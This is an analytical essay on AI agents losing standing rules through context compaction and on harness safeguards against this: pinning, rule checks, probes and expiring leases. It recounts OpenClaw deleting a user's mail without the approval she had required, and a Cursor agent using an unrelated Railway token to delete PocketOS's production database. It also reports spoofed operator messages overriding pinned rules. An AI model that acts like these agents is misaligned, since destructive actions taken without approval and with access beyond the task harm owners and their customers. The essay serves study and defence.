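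More repetitions would not have closed this gap. If an agent succeeds in all of n independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts its failure rate below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred runs without a failure would suggest a rate below 3 per cent, but only for runs like those tested. A tester who wants to know whether a rule survives compaction can count only the trials in which compaction happened between the instruction and the action, and Yue apparently had none.

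She could have tested this on the toy inbox. OpenClaw had a command, `/compact`, that forced compaction. Yue could have given her instruction, sent `/compact`, asked the agent to continue its review and checked whether it still waited for approval. One success would not have proved much, since the model may write a different summary each time, but a failure would have lost only a few test emails. She could have tested the stop command in the same session by typing whatever she would type in an emergency.

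### The approval gate, then and now

OpenClaw already had a halt gate that could have enforced Yue's rule. OpenClaw's *Exec Approvals*, in a copy from February 2026, compares it to a safety interlock. On the strictest prompting setting, the gateway held every command until the owner approved it, which they could do from a chat app. By default, the gate failed closed, refusing the command if the prompt could not reach anyone. The setting was in a file outside the conversation, so compaction could not alter it.

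But the gate did nothing in a default installation. OpenClaw was supposed to run commands in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Sandboxing was off by default, so it ran them directly on the owner's computer without asking for approval.

The gate would also have been awkward for this job because its list of pre-approved commands covered whole programs, regardless of what the agent used them to do. Yue's agent searched her mail with a program called gog. If the agent also used gog to trash emails, Yue could either have pre-approved both searching and trashing or approved every search by hand.

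The developers updated the stop phrases in version 2026.2.24, dated 25 February, two days after Yue's posts. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), the new version recognised more phrases, several other languages and messages ending in punctuation. The expanded list included all three of Yue's attempts. The original code change included a test to ensure that "do not do that" would not stop the agent, so the developers seem to have hesitated over adding that phrase.

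Their hesitation is understandable, since an owner might say the same about a single email. The gateway still requires an exact match, so people can ask the agent to stop a newsletter without halting the agent itself. But a mistaken halt usually does little harm, while a missed one may lead to the loss of an inbox. No list can include everything a worried person might type. The current documentation no longer lists "wait", which worked in February.

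OpenClaw also now tries by default to pass ordinary messages to the agent during a run, according to its *Steering queue* page, but they still do not interrupt a tool call in progress. The page warns that a plain-language request to stop does not confirm that the agent has stopped. A recognised stop command is handled separately and reports the outcome, which someone away from the computer needs to know.

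Approval is still optional. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, from September 2026, describes the standard installation as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, with commands running on the owner's computer without prompts. An explicit request for a sandbox now fails if none exists, whereas the command previously ran unprotected. Owners can also choose a "cautious" preset that prompts them before running any command not on their list of allowed commands. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, that list can now restrict a program's arguments too, so an owner could allow gog to search without asking but require approval before it trashes anything.

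Read-only access could have protected Yue's mailbox with the fewest prompts, much as a read-only database account could have protected Lemkin's records. Yue had asked only for suggestions, and Google offers a permission that lets a program read Gmail without changing it. After reading the suggestions, she could have deleted the emails herself or granted wider access just for the deletions.

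## Checking that a standing rule is still in force

Nobody confirmed Yue's explanation that compaction had dropped her approval rule, but researchers have since produced the same effect deliberately. Their experiments measure how often summarization drops a rule and what the agent does afterwards. The results also help show what a harness should check before it lets an agent continue.

### The Governance Decay experiment

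Chen (2026) wrote nine simulated office tasks for *Governance Decay*. Each begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Harmless requests then lengthen the conversation before a final request for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. That request contains everything the agent needs to carry it out, so the agent can't fail merely for lack of information. No tools actually run; ordinary code inspects the resulting tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an address outside the company's domain.

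Chen tested seven models under seven conditions, with three attempts at each task, for a total of 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition. The models took the forbidden action in 47 per cent of episodes when they had no rule, and in none when the rule was in view and the conversation was intact. After a single compaction, they took it in 30 per cent.

The models differed widely. After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rule in 59 per cent of episodes, Gemini-3.5-flash in 4 per cent and GLM-5.1 in none. DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule at all (37 per cent). Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule, but chance could explain much of the difference, which is 16 episodes against 10, out of 27 each. There is stronger evidence that compaction increases violations overall. In a larger run of 1,080 episodes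 with five of the models, the increase was 37 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 31 to 43.

Chen also had a separate language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. It found the rule in 90 summaries, and no agent broke the rule after reading one of those. The rule was missing from another 315, and agents who read those broke it 38 per cent of the time. A simple keyword search gave similar results, with violation rates of 1 per cent when the rule was found and 43 per cent when it wasn't. Some of the summaries came from a part of the study on deliberate tampering, which found that text planted in an agent's context can make a summary more likely to omit a rule.

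In a real deployment, none of these breaches would have raised an alarm.

### Who wrote the summary

A long conversation might weaken a rule even without compaction, so Chen tested the effects of length and compaction separately on GLM-5.1. The model obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60 per cent of the time. The rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

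Usually the model that writes the summary then carries on as the agent. Chen gave the two jobs to different models, using the five tasks with organisational rules and 15 episodes for each pairing. The violation rates were:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

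GLM's good record evidently came from its summaries, because it broke the rule about half the time when it worked from another model's. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. That seems slightly too strong, since DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93 per cent of episodes with one agent and 33 per cent with another. Still, GLM's summaries helped every agent, so a team that switches to a cheaper model for summaries should retest its rules even if the agent hasn't changed.

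The effect of compaction also depended on the kind of rule. Five of the nine rules were arbitrary company policies: email only colleagues, write only in English, send status reports through a set channel, deploy only to one region, and buy nothing above $100. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 points on average. The other four were safety norms against destroying production data, reading a secret key, disclosing a customer's social security number, and switching off audit logs. Violations of these rose by only 6 points, and violations of the last two didn't rise at all. Training already leads models to refuse such requests, so losing the written rule makes little difference.

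The test request has to be one that only the standing rule forbids. If a tester asks the agent to leak a customer's social security number and it refuses, that shows very little about whether the company's $100 limit is still in the context. Yue's rule could be tested this way because deleting old email is acceptable when the owner has agreed to it.

When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent. Few real harnesses would summarise hours of work in 15 words, and Chen chose tight limits for the main experiment, so the 30 per cent figure is not a forecast for any particular product. But real sessions may go through compaction many times, and in Chen's test violations reached 78 per cent after four rounds.

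Summaries also drop users' instructions in real use. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, extracted 269 instructions that programmers had given a coding agent before a compaction, drawn from 44 sessions. The next summary omitted 19 per cent of them. It lost only 6.2 per cent of requests for features, but 36.8 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can work out which features were requested from its half-finished code, but an instruction such as "don't touch the billing module" may exist only in the conversation.

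Salle and colleagues also ran agents on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule omitted from one stays lost. These omissions did not explain the cheating, however, because the agents began cheating before the first summary.

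Chen found that compaction caused no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of operator instructions that many harnesses put at the start of every call to the model and exempt from compaction. The increase was 50 points when the same rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool. An operator who knows the rules in advance should therefore put them in the system message, after checking that the harness preserves it. That doesn't help with a rule that a user types into the chat halfway through the job.

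### Constraint Pinning

For those rules, Chen proposes Constraint Pinning. The harness copies each rule into a separate store that compaction cannot change. After every compaction, it reinserts the exact wording into the context and checks that the new context still contains the rule. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, under half a per cent of a 10,000-token history.

With pinning, violations fell to zero for all seven models. Zero violations in 189 episodes suggests a true rate below about 1.6 per cent under the same conditions, by the 3/n rule of thumb. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99 per cent of the actions on permitted versions of the tasks, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was only in the conversation.

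Even with the rules pinned, violations rose to 17 per cent when a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace them. Labelling the pinned rules as the operator's and as impossible to override from the conversation only lowered the rate to 10 per cent. Chen argues that a model cannot reliably tell a genuine operator from an impostor when both appear only as text in its context, so real changes to the rules need to arrive by a separate, trusted route. Pinning also requires a rule that somebody can quote, so it can't preserve an understanding that the user and the agent reached over several messages but never stated.

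The harness also has to identify which user instructions are standing rules. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a small language model read each user message and add any standing instruction to a list, which the harness appended to every summary. The list captured over 90 per cent of the instructions, while the ordinary summaries in their tests kept 17 per cent on average. A user could reasonably ask to see the list, because a rule that the small model leaves off it may be lost when the conversation is summarised.

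Wang and colleagues also staged a version of Yue's incident. Their agent deleted nothing before compaction in 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary had lost the rule in 75 sessions, and 28 of the 30 breaches happened in those. The breach rate when the rule was lost was therefore 37 per cent, close to Chen's 38 per cent.

They then repeated the sessions from the same summaries, but restated the rule in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In the session they describe in detail, the summary had changed the job from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. A summary like that conflicts with the restated rule, which may be why restating it worked less well here than in Chen's tasks, though the model was also different. In all 13 sessions, the harness could have confirmed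 that the rule was in the context.

### Rules that fade while still in view

A rule may also lose its effect without anybody deleting it. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials in which models investigated a simulated server fault. Early in each trial, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as putting the incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. The file stayed in the context, which never exceeded 35,000 tokens, well within the models' limits.

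Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 per cent of trials at turn 5, 33 per cent at turn 16 and 20 per cent at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time. Gamage sees this as a general pattern in which models obey prohibitions less often as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements, and attributes it to the model attending less to the policy as other text accumulates.

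The results are more mixed than that. In the same model, compliance with the ban on code blocks fell to 53 per cent, but compliance with the other three prohibitions was still at least 87 per cent at the twenty-fifth turn. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rule at any conversation length, while Qwen 3.5 often failed to produce one of the required phrases from the start. Gamage also acknowledges that a ban on bullet points is very different from a ban on deleting customer records, but did not test the effect of that difference.

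The incident number may have lasted for a simpler reason. Each reply that contains it becomes part of the context and gives the model another example to copy, while obeying a ban adds no such example. Gamage's design can't separate this explanation from the attention one. Under either, an agent could keep including a required phrase after it has stopped obeying a ban, so a monitor that looks only for the phrase could miss the failure.

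*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what happens to rules when a harness can't fit everything into the context. A rule can be dropped, weakened, or kept word for word but attached to the wrong thing. For example, "never delete this folder" can remain after the message identifying the folder has been removed. Santos-Grueiro's remedy, SafeContext, labels each piece of text as policy or data, reserves part of the context for policy, and repeats short reminders near the latest request when space runs low.

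SafeContext has a similar design to Constraint Pinning, but its results were far weaker. Pinning with reminders raised the share of answers that followed every rule from about 3 per cent to 6 per cent compared with cutting off old text, but made no overall difference compared with a good structured summary. Santos-Grueiro used small models, mostly of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a context of only 260 tokens, so the results probably apply more to extremely crowded contexts than to a typical agent. They do show that a visible rule may have little effect on a weak model.

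Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every seven to ten turns for the two models whose compliance faded most clearly, but does not report testing this. Wang and colleagues recorded 13 breaches in sessions where the rule was restated, which suggests that repetition helps but is not enough.

### What four kinds of check prove

A harness can check a standing rule in several ways, and a pass means something different in each.

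The easiest check is to confirm that the rule's text is present. Just before each call to the model, ordinary code searches the assembled context for the exact wording. It should not look for a paraphrase in the summary, because it would need another model to judge whether "be careful with deletions" still means "ask before deleting". The check is useful even when the harness pins the rule, because pinning can fail. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the rules in force did not fit the space reserved for them in 25 of 48 cases. A harness without a check called the model anyway, with some of the rules missing. When the harness checked that the full set fitted, it stopped in all 25 cases. A pass proves that the model received the rule, but the model may still disobey it.

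Asking the model to restate its rules is a stronger check, because it shows that the model can retrieve the rule from the rest of its context. The check works only if the question leaves out the answer, which Yue's question included. A better prompt is "List the instructions that currently limit what you may do", and the harness can compare the reply with its own list. Restating the rule also puts it back among the most recent text, which may help by itself.

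A model can restate a fact and then act against it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents a project whose steps they were to perform only once, and showed them an accurate checklist throughout. In one episode, the agent replied that a step was already marked as done on the checklist, and booked it again in the same message.

A probe directly tests whether the agent still obeys the rule. The harness copies the current context, adds a request that only the rule forbids, and checks which tool call the model generates. The copy has dummy tools, and the harness discards it afterwards so that the test doesn't affect the real conversation. For Yue's agent, the request might have been to continue tidying a mailbox containing three invented emails. The closest published test is a set of multiple-choice questions that Wang and colleagues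 gave models after compaction, with one answer that followed the user's rule and one that broke it.

A probe requires a full call to the model, and a single pass is weak evidence. In Chen's experiment, agents that had lost a rule broke it only 38 per cent of the time, so one probe would miss the loss 62 per cent of the time. Five independent probes would all miss it about 9 per cent of the time (0.62⁵), but real probes probably wouldn't be fully independent, since they share a context. A model might also recognise the test, or follow the rule on three invented emails but break it when handling three thousand real ones.

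The last check is for rules enforced by a gate outside the model, where the harness can confirm that the gate is running without involving the model. An "alive" message is not enough, because the gate may be running with outdated rules. The gate should also report which version of the rules it has loaded, and the harness should occasionally send it a harmless but forbidden call and confirm that it refuses. A pass shows that the gate will block the cases it covers, whatever has happened to the model's context.

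Zhang and colleagues give some idea of how much that helps. Without extra reasoning at each turn, one large model completed 38 per cent of projects correctly from the conversation alone and 55 per cent with the accurate checklist. Explicit instructions at each turn raised this to 84 per cent, and a gate that refused wrong bookings raised it to 98 per cent. When the model reasoned before each turn, the results with the gate and with the instructions no longer differed significantly. On another benchmark, where the right action depended on interpreting free text, a smaller model did worse with the gate's judgement enforced than with no help. A later section covers rules enforced in code.

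### A heartbeat that can take permission away

Running any of these checks achieves little if the agent can carry on after a failure. Two older devices deal with that problem.

A watchdog timer restarts a machine unless the software resets the timer before it runs out. Frozen software can't reset it, so the machine restarts. But if an independent routine resets the timer every second, the machine may keep running while its main program is stuck. In the same way, a heartbeat that a harness sends on a fixed schedule shows that the harness is running, but not that the agent still has its rules. The harness should send the heartbeat only after a rule check has passed.

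A lease gives its holder permission to use a resource for a limited time. If renewal fails for any reason, the permission lapses. A lease has an advantage over a watchdog, which must be working to stop anything. Once the lease expires, the resource rejects requests by default, even if the harness has crashed and a background script is still running.

*HearthNet* (2026), a design for smart homes run by several agents, requires an agent to get a short-lived lease before it can change a device. A central component checks the request against a file of rules and issues the lease, which names the agent, the device, the permitted operation, the version of the rules and the expiry time. The software attached to each device rejects a command if the lease is missing, expired or tied to an old version of the rules.

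For a standing rule, the lease should also be tied to the agent's context. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) asks whether permission granted to an agent remains valid after its model, memory or harness has changed. Compaction is a change of that sort, since the model that continues the job is working from different text. The harness can number each version of the context, add one at every compaction, and treat any lease from an earlier version as expired:

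```
def before_tool_call(call):
    if call.read_only:
        return
    lease = session.lease
    stale = (lease is None
             or lease.context_version != session.context_version
             or lease.actions_left == 0)
    if stale or call.irreversible:
        lease = session.lease = check_rules_and_renew()
    if lease is None:       # a check failed or did not answer
        pause_agent_and_alert_owner(call)
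        raise NoPermission(call)
    lease.actions_left -= 1
```

Suppose a lease covers 20 actions and compaction happens after the seventh. The version number goes from 3 to 4. When the model next generates a call that would change something, the harness finds a lease for version 3 and runs the checks. The rule's text is missing, so there is no new lease, the call doesn't run, and the owner receives an alert containing the call. The agent can still read, so it can report how far it got.

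If the rule's text is missing from the context, the harness could reinsert it and try again before alerting anyone, provided it records each repair and alerts the owner if repairs become frequent. It shouldn't do this after a failed probe, because the rule may have been in the context all along.

The code above controls only calls that go through the harness. For the most dangerous actions, the outside service should therefore enforce the lease too, by requiring a credential that expires after a few minutes. The harness requests a new credential only when the checks pass. The agent must never be able to renew its own lease, because a model that has lost the rule could then grant itself permission.

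Designs like this seem rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none that revoke them as circumstances change or let them expire.

### How many actions go unguarded

Suppose the harness checks the rule after every k actions, and the rule is equally likely to disappear before any one of them. If it disappears before the first action after a check, all k actions go unguarded. If it disappears before the last, only one does. The average is:

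(1 + 2 + … + k) / k = (k + 1) / 2

If a check runs every k actions, an agent that loses the rule takes roughly k/2 actions on average before anyone finds out. With a check every 20 actions, that is about 10 actions, and 20 at worst.

That assumes the check always detects the loss. If it detects the loss with probability q, the harness needs 1/q checks on average, and each extra check adds k actions. The expected number of unguarded actions is then about k/2 + k(1/q − 1). A single probe with q = 0.38, repeated every 20 actions, would leave about 43 actions unguarded on average. Using more probes per check may therefore help more than running one probe slightly more often.

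Counting actions can also understate the harm, because a single command can trash most of a mailbox. Halving k would only cut the average number of unguarded steps from ten to five, and any one of them could be such a command. The harness should instead run the checks immediately before every irreversible action, whatever the schedule. Then no irreversible action goes ahead after a detectable loss of the rule, no matter when or why it was lost.

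A rule usually disappears at a predictable moment. The best-documented cause is compaction, which the harness carries out itself, so it can run a check immediately afterwards. That check finds the loss before the agent takes another step, whereas a regularly scheduled check might find it k actions later. Regular checks are still useful for gradual fading, which doesn't happen at a single moment, and for faults that nobody has thought of.

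The check before an irreversible action has to apply to the context that produced the action. If the harness checks the rule, compacts the text and then runs a call that the model generates from the new summary, the check's result is out of date. The version number in the code prevents this. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a more general form, in which a gateway rejects an action when it would take effect if the agent's authority has changed since the action was approved.

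How often a harness can run a check depends on the time and effort the check takes. Searching for a line of text takes almost no time, so a harness can do it before every call (k = 1). Probes are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to save them for compactions and irreversible actions. Asking a person to renew the lease takes the most effort. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests tire people out and lead them to grant broad, remembered approvals, while too few leave an agent with permissions that no longer fit the task. A person should hear about a failed check but doesn't need to approve each successful one.

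### Marker phrases in use

Some developers already use a homemade heartbeat, a trivial instruction in the file their coding agent reads that tells it to begin each reply with a particular name. When the name stops appearing, they assume the agent is no longer following the file. *The Canary Trick*, a blog post from AgentsRoom, which sells software for working with agents, reports that the name usually disappears a turn or two before the agent starts making things up.

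That is a vendor's claim, and Gamage's results give a reason to doubt it. An agent that starts every reply with a name has dozens of earlier examples to copy, so it may keep using the name after it stops following other rules. Mistral Large 3 kept including the incident number in the same way while it broke the ban on bullet points. The instruction to use the name may also be stored separately from the rule. If the harness reloads the instruction file at every turn, that instruction will survive every compaction, while a rule that the user typed into the chat may be lost in the first. Yue's agent could have kept greeting her by name throughout the deletions.

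A missing name is still worth acting on because it suggests that something has changed, but its presence is very weak evidence that the agent is following any other instruction. The trick also depends on somebody reading the replies, so it is least useful for an agent that runs for hours unattended. A harness could look for the name and pause the agent when it is absent, but it could just as well look for the rule itself.

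The evidence for more formal heartbeats is thin. There appears to be no published trial in which an expiring lease stopped agents that had lost a standing rule during real work. In Shajari's scenario tests with a simulated stockbroker, the software rejected out-of-date actions as designed. The experiments on compaction show that the problem exists and that pinning reduces it, at least in simulated tasks. They don't show how much a lease would add once the rule is pinned, or how often it would halt an agent needlessly. There is also some evidence that a lost rule may do no harm. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the harness removed or damaged the rule in all 20 runs designed to do so, but no model proposed a forbidden action, perhaps because the tool descriptions hinted at what was allowed.

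Pinning and the text check add so little overhead that this evidence is enough to justify adopting them. A team considering probes and leases would do better to measure them first, by removing a rule from a test agent's context and counting how many actions the agent takes before it stops.

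## PocketOS: one call that deleted a database and its backups

A harness treats a shell command as one line of text, and that command can reach any outside service for which the agent has a key. On Friday 24 April 2026, such a command deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The database was hosted by Railway, a cloud provider.

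### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk. To do that, it needed a token for Railway's API, which lets programs control Railway's services. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.

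The agent then sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request containing a volume ID. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database and all its volume-level backups.

Railway confirmed the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its developer relations engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, printed the same command and agreed that the agent had found the token on the user's machine. The API treated the request like any other authenticated one.

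Why the agent made the call is much less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against taking this answer for a real confession, and the answer deserves no more trust than the Replit agent's explanation. The claim about staging can at least be compared with the command, which contained a volume ID but no environment. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* treats a volume in a particular environment as a separate object, a "volume instance", so nothing in the request limited the deletion to staging.

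The deletion triggered no alert. Railway would have emailed a restore link if someone had deleted the volume in its dashboard, but it sent none for a deletion through the API. Crane still noticed quickly and was writing to Railway's executives within ten minutes, but the agent had finished long before then.

### What came back, and from where

On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms use payment records, calendars and emails to rebuild the bookings made since that backup.

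The "30 hours" in many reports is the time between the deletion and Crane's post, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. The data came back on Sunday, so PocketOS was without it for about two days. Crane said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored it within 30 minutes of finding out (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Cooper also said 30 minutes, but counted from when the two men connected. Crane's first post already quoted a reply from Cooper, so the 30 minutes covers the repair but not most of the wait.

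Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Crane and Railway both confirmed it, but no outsider seems to have compared the restored records with the lost ones.

It is less clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab wrote that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups. He also wrote that the call had made PocketOS's own backups "look unavailable", which suggests that some of them still existed. Crane's statement that the call deleted them was reasonable given what he could see and Railway's documentation, which warned at least two months earlier that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

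### Would anything have stopped it?

The written rules were the only barrier that applied to this agent, and they failed. Crane had safety rules in his project's configuration, and Cursor adds its own. The rule the agent quoted in its explanation forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the agent's request to a cloud provider wasn't a git command. A person would probably understand that the rule was meant to cover other destructive actions too, but a program enforcing it as written would have allowed the deletion. Anyone translating such a rule into code should describe the effect it forbids, such as destroying stored data, and then list every way to cause it.

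Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab answered that Railway also offered tokens limited to a workspace or a project, and that PocketOS had one with access to the whole account. He conceded that the token-creation page didn't make the choice obvious.

A token limited to staging would have blocked the call if the volume belonged to production. But PocketOS wanted a token for managing domains, and if those were the live domains, the token needed access to production. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation as of December 2026, a project token covers one environment, but none of the three kinds of token that a customer can create in the dashboard is restricted to certain operations. It seems, then, that the narrowest token that could manage production's domains could also delete its volumes. Crane was wrong to say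 that Railway had no scoped tokens, but it did lack one limited to managing domains, which he needed.

This API answers an unauthorised request with HTTP status 200, the code for success, and puts "Not Authorized" in the response body. A harness that logs only the status code would therefore record a blocked deletion as a successful call.

Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a separate server, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens that are never stored on disk. An agent with shell access could still find an old token in a file and call the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

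Crane's first demand was a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete alone. Programmers objected that APIs are meant for communication between programs, with no person present to confirm anything. The objection holds for a confirmation that only requires typing "DELETE", because a model can type it. Railway's command-line tool can ask for confirmation before deleting a volume, but the example in its help text includes `--yes`, which confirms the deletion in advance.

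It is weaker against a confirmation that the resource itself enforces. The service can accept the request without changing the volume, then ask the owner to confirm through another channel, such as a phone app. That would have stopped the PocketOS agent, as long as it had no access to the phone. Legitimate scripts would also have to wait for a person, so a service might ask only about volumes that a live application is using.

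Backups held elsewhere would not have prevented the deletion, but they limit how much data a deletion destroys. PocketOS had one, but it was three months old. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises customers to practise restoring a backup and write down how long it took and how old the data was. PocketOS would have discovered the backup's age if it had done this in early April.

At least one backup should also be stored with another company. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund worth $124 billion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), the fund had copies in other Google regions, but only its backup with a third party protected it.

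### Sorting actions by how they can be undone

The remaining barrier, delayed deletion, changes what the command does. Sorting an agent's actions by what it takes to reverse them shows why that helps.

| Class | Example | Sensible control |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | List the volumes | Run it and log it |
| Can be undone at any time | Edit a file whose old versions are stored | Run it, then read the result back |
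| Can be undone until a deadline | Delete a volume that the provider keeps for 48 hours | Run it and tell the owner the deadline |
| Can be repaired at a cost | Refund the wrong customer | Ask for approval above a set amount |
| Final | Destroy the only copy | Halt until a person approves |

You can't determine a command's class from its name alone. In April 2026, deleting a Railway volume from the dashboard belonged in the third row, because the customer had 48 hours to change their mind, but deleting the same volume through the API belonged in the last row. If a harness can't determine which row applies, it should assume the last one.

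An undo can also be incomplete. When PocketOS restored its old backup, its newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe continued to bill them. Crane expected it to take weeks to reconcile the two.

Delayed deletion moves an action from the last row to the third. The service cuts off access to the data but keeps the bytes for a fixed period, W. The owner can recover everything as long as

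time to notice + time to cancel < W

The PocketOS founder noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so a W of 48 hours would have left nearly two days to reverse it. Cutting off access immediately helps because an application without its database breaks visibly while the data is still recoverable. Losing an archive that nobody opens causes no visible failure. If the time to notice follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 hours, about 2 per cent of mistaken deletions go unnoticed for more than 48 hours (e⁻⁴). With a mean of 48 hours, 37 per cent do (e⁻¹). Rarely used data therefore needs a longer delay, or a notice that goes out even if nobody has noticed the loss.

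### A delete in two steps

Railway had introduced this delay for volumes in August, eight months before the incident (Railway, 2025). Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* explains how it works.

1. The server checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account has two-factor authentication, asks for the second factor.
2. It marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours away and emails the administrators.
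3. It waits for a cancellation or for the time to run out.
4. On cancellation, it clears the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise a second process destroys the data.

If the waiting process fails, it clears the deletion time and reports the error, so the data stays in place. An earlier part of the code failed open, deleting the volume at once if the request lacked either the flag asking for a delay or the user's name. It would be safer to delay every deletion unless the caller has a separate permission to skip the wait, and an agent should never hold that permission.

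Railway's staff already knew that the API deleted volumes without the dashboard's delay. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong production volume through the same `volumeDelete` call. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether Railway had any snapshot. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent because the API bypassed the dashboard's safeguard. The reply did not mention disaster backups.

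Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours as well. Abdelwahab added that the company had also delayed the deletion of backups.

The delay inconveniences people who do want to delete a volume. One user removed a service and then couldn't reinstall it because the old volume still counted towards the account's storage limit. The answer in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* was that customers couldn't force the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another user, meirelon, received the reply "deleted", found the volume still listed, and tried four more times before reporting a bug. The deletion was still queued. Meirelon suggested changing the message to "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", which would also give an agent a reason not to retry. Some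 customers may have a stronger reason to object, such as wanting to delete a leaked file of personal data the same day.

These drawbacks look small next to the loss of a company's records. But the delay covers only what the provider counts as deletion. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer who had replaced a production volume in May learned from a reply that the grace period applies to deleting a volume, not to wiping it. In the summer, *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux) reported that an agent had connected a new program to the production database and the program had overwritten the data. Railway did not offer to restore it. To recover from an overwrite, a service has to keep earlier versions of the data. Railway sells a feature that can return a database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, but the customer has to turn it on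 beforehand.

### Who was responsible

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He argued that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands but relied on text that a model may ignore, and that Railway invited customers to connect agents to an API with no confirmation step. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that permitted everything, but acknowledged that the old endpoint lacked the delay. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed the decision to give an agent access to production. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision knowingly. PocketOS left a powerful key where the agent could read it, believing that the key only managed domains.

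The case against Railway is strong because it had already built the protection, left one route without it, and seen a customer lose data through that route. Its API guide did warn that the call permanently deletes the volume, but the model that made the call hadn't read the guide, by its own account. PocketOS is responsible for the age of its independent backup, which no vendor controlled. Cursor's share of the responsibility is the hardest to assess, because Crane published neither the full session log nor his settings for approving commands, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. PocketOS bears more of it if those settings let commands run without approval, and Cursor bears more if its guardrails were on and missed the call.

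### The same mistake on a developer's own disk

Providers' delays don't protect files on a personal computer. Tom's Hardware reported two such losses in August 2026, in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* and *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. In the best-described case, a developer reported in September that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The evidence is thin because the story rests on one Reddit post that has since disappeared, and the other reports add no independent witness. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says "allegedly" for that reason.

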